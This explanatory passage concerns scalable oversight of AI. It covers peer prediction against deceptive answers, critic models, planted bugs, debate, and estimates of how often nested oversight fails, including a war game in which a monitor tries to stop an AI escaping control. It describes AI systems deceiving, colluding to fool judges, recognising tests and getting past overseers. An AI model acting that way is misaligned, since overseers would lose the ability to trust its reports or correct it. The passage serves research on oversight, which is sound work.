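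To test the method in training, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the trained model's size. The DPO training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, it had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on deceptive answers, so the experiment does not show that peer prediction can improve a normal model.

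Weak experts often work better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone has little need of a witness, so it matters less whether the witness is honest. In one test, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so a poor choice of expert can reverse the incentive. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

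The results also vary by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions could be a particular problem, because an answer that repeats one helps to predict every other answer that repeats it.

The proof of honesty also doesn't cover collusion. In an experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deceptive majorities, though not reliably.

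### Can a helper trained on approval be trusted?

A helper trained on raters' approval might learn to mislead them, just like the policies it is meant to check. A supervisor who needs help because the task is too hard may also be unable to tell whether the help is good.

A stated flaw may be easier to check than a whole answer, but this protects supervisors only if they check it. In the debates between gpt-oss models, the judge checked solutions for itself far less often when a critic was present, and people also over-rely on models' verdicts. A helper can also mislead by leaving out a flaw, which gives the supervisor no claim to check.

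Planted errors offer more protection, because the person who planted a bug knows whether the critic found it. But that person isn't an impartial rater. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated critiques based on their own bug descriptions more highly than independent raters did. Planted bugs also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert more natural errors, but such a model could hardly be relied on to plant kinds of errors it can't recognise. A critic that can't recognise them either could pass every test and still miss them in real work.

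A capable helper might also learn to recognise when it is being tested. McAleese and colleagues' larger classifiers were better at telling altered programs from unaltered ones, perhaps only because they were better at noticing the bugs. But if a helper could identify planted errors by some other sign, good results on them would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The third reply is to set helpers against each other, so that one gains by exposing what another conceals. The successful debates support this, because the critic's objections led judges to reject more wrong solutions. But the approach fails if the helpers cooperate, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Peer prediction can also reward deception once half the models take part in it.

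Opposing helpers can also fail without cooperating if they miss the same errors. In the debate experiment, one model played both proposer and critic, and the critic mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether a critic from another model family would have caught more wrong solutions.

Training can make blind spots shared by the policy and its helper more important. Suppose that neither can recognise the flaw in a tenth of the policy's flawed answers. If training removes 90% of the other flawed answers and none of these, those answers will make up 53% of the flawed answers that remain. The helper will find fewer problems, partly because the policy has improved and partly because more of the remaining flaws are ones the helper can't recognise. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that policies and evaluators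 that learn together may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. Developers can detect these problems only with a measure that the helper did not shape, such as a later real-world outcome or an audit by experts who haven't seen its comments.

### When the supervised model pulls ahead

An honest helper may still be too weak for the model it supervises. Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly supervision fails as the gap in ability widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent:

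- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer hidden among them.
- In debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side.
- In the backdoor game, a reviewer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- In a role-played war game, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a company's control.

They described the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a game and the opponent has a rating of H, then

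P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then related each model's rating in a game to its general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

This allowed them to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea. Dividing a large gap into steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game when both models have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher. With two steps, each succeeds 76%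 of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

For a 400-point gap in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

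The chances fall further as the supervised model gets stronger. Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate implies almost no useful supervision at that gap.

Results from the individual games were somewhat more encouraging. In debate and the war game, stronger overseers did better, while stronger opponents gained little or no advantage. In the backdoor game, stronger opponents won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked, and those were no harder to detect than the working backdoors of weaker models.

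The percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to these simplified games, on the assumption that the steps of nested oversight are independent. The models attacked or deceived because they were prompted to, whereas RLHF could train a policy specifically to get past its overseer. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability, since they depend on which answers users prefer. Engels and colleagues would like to see the method tried in more realistic settings, including RLHF.
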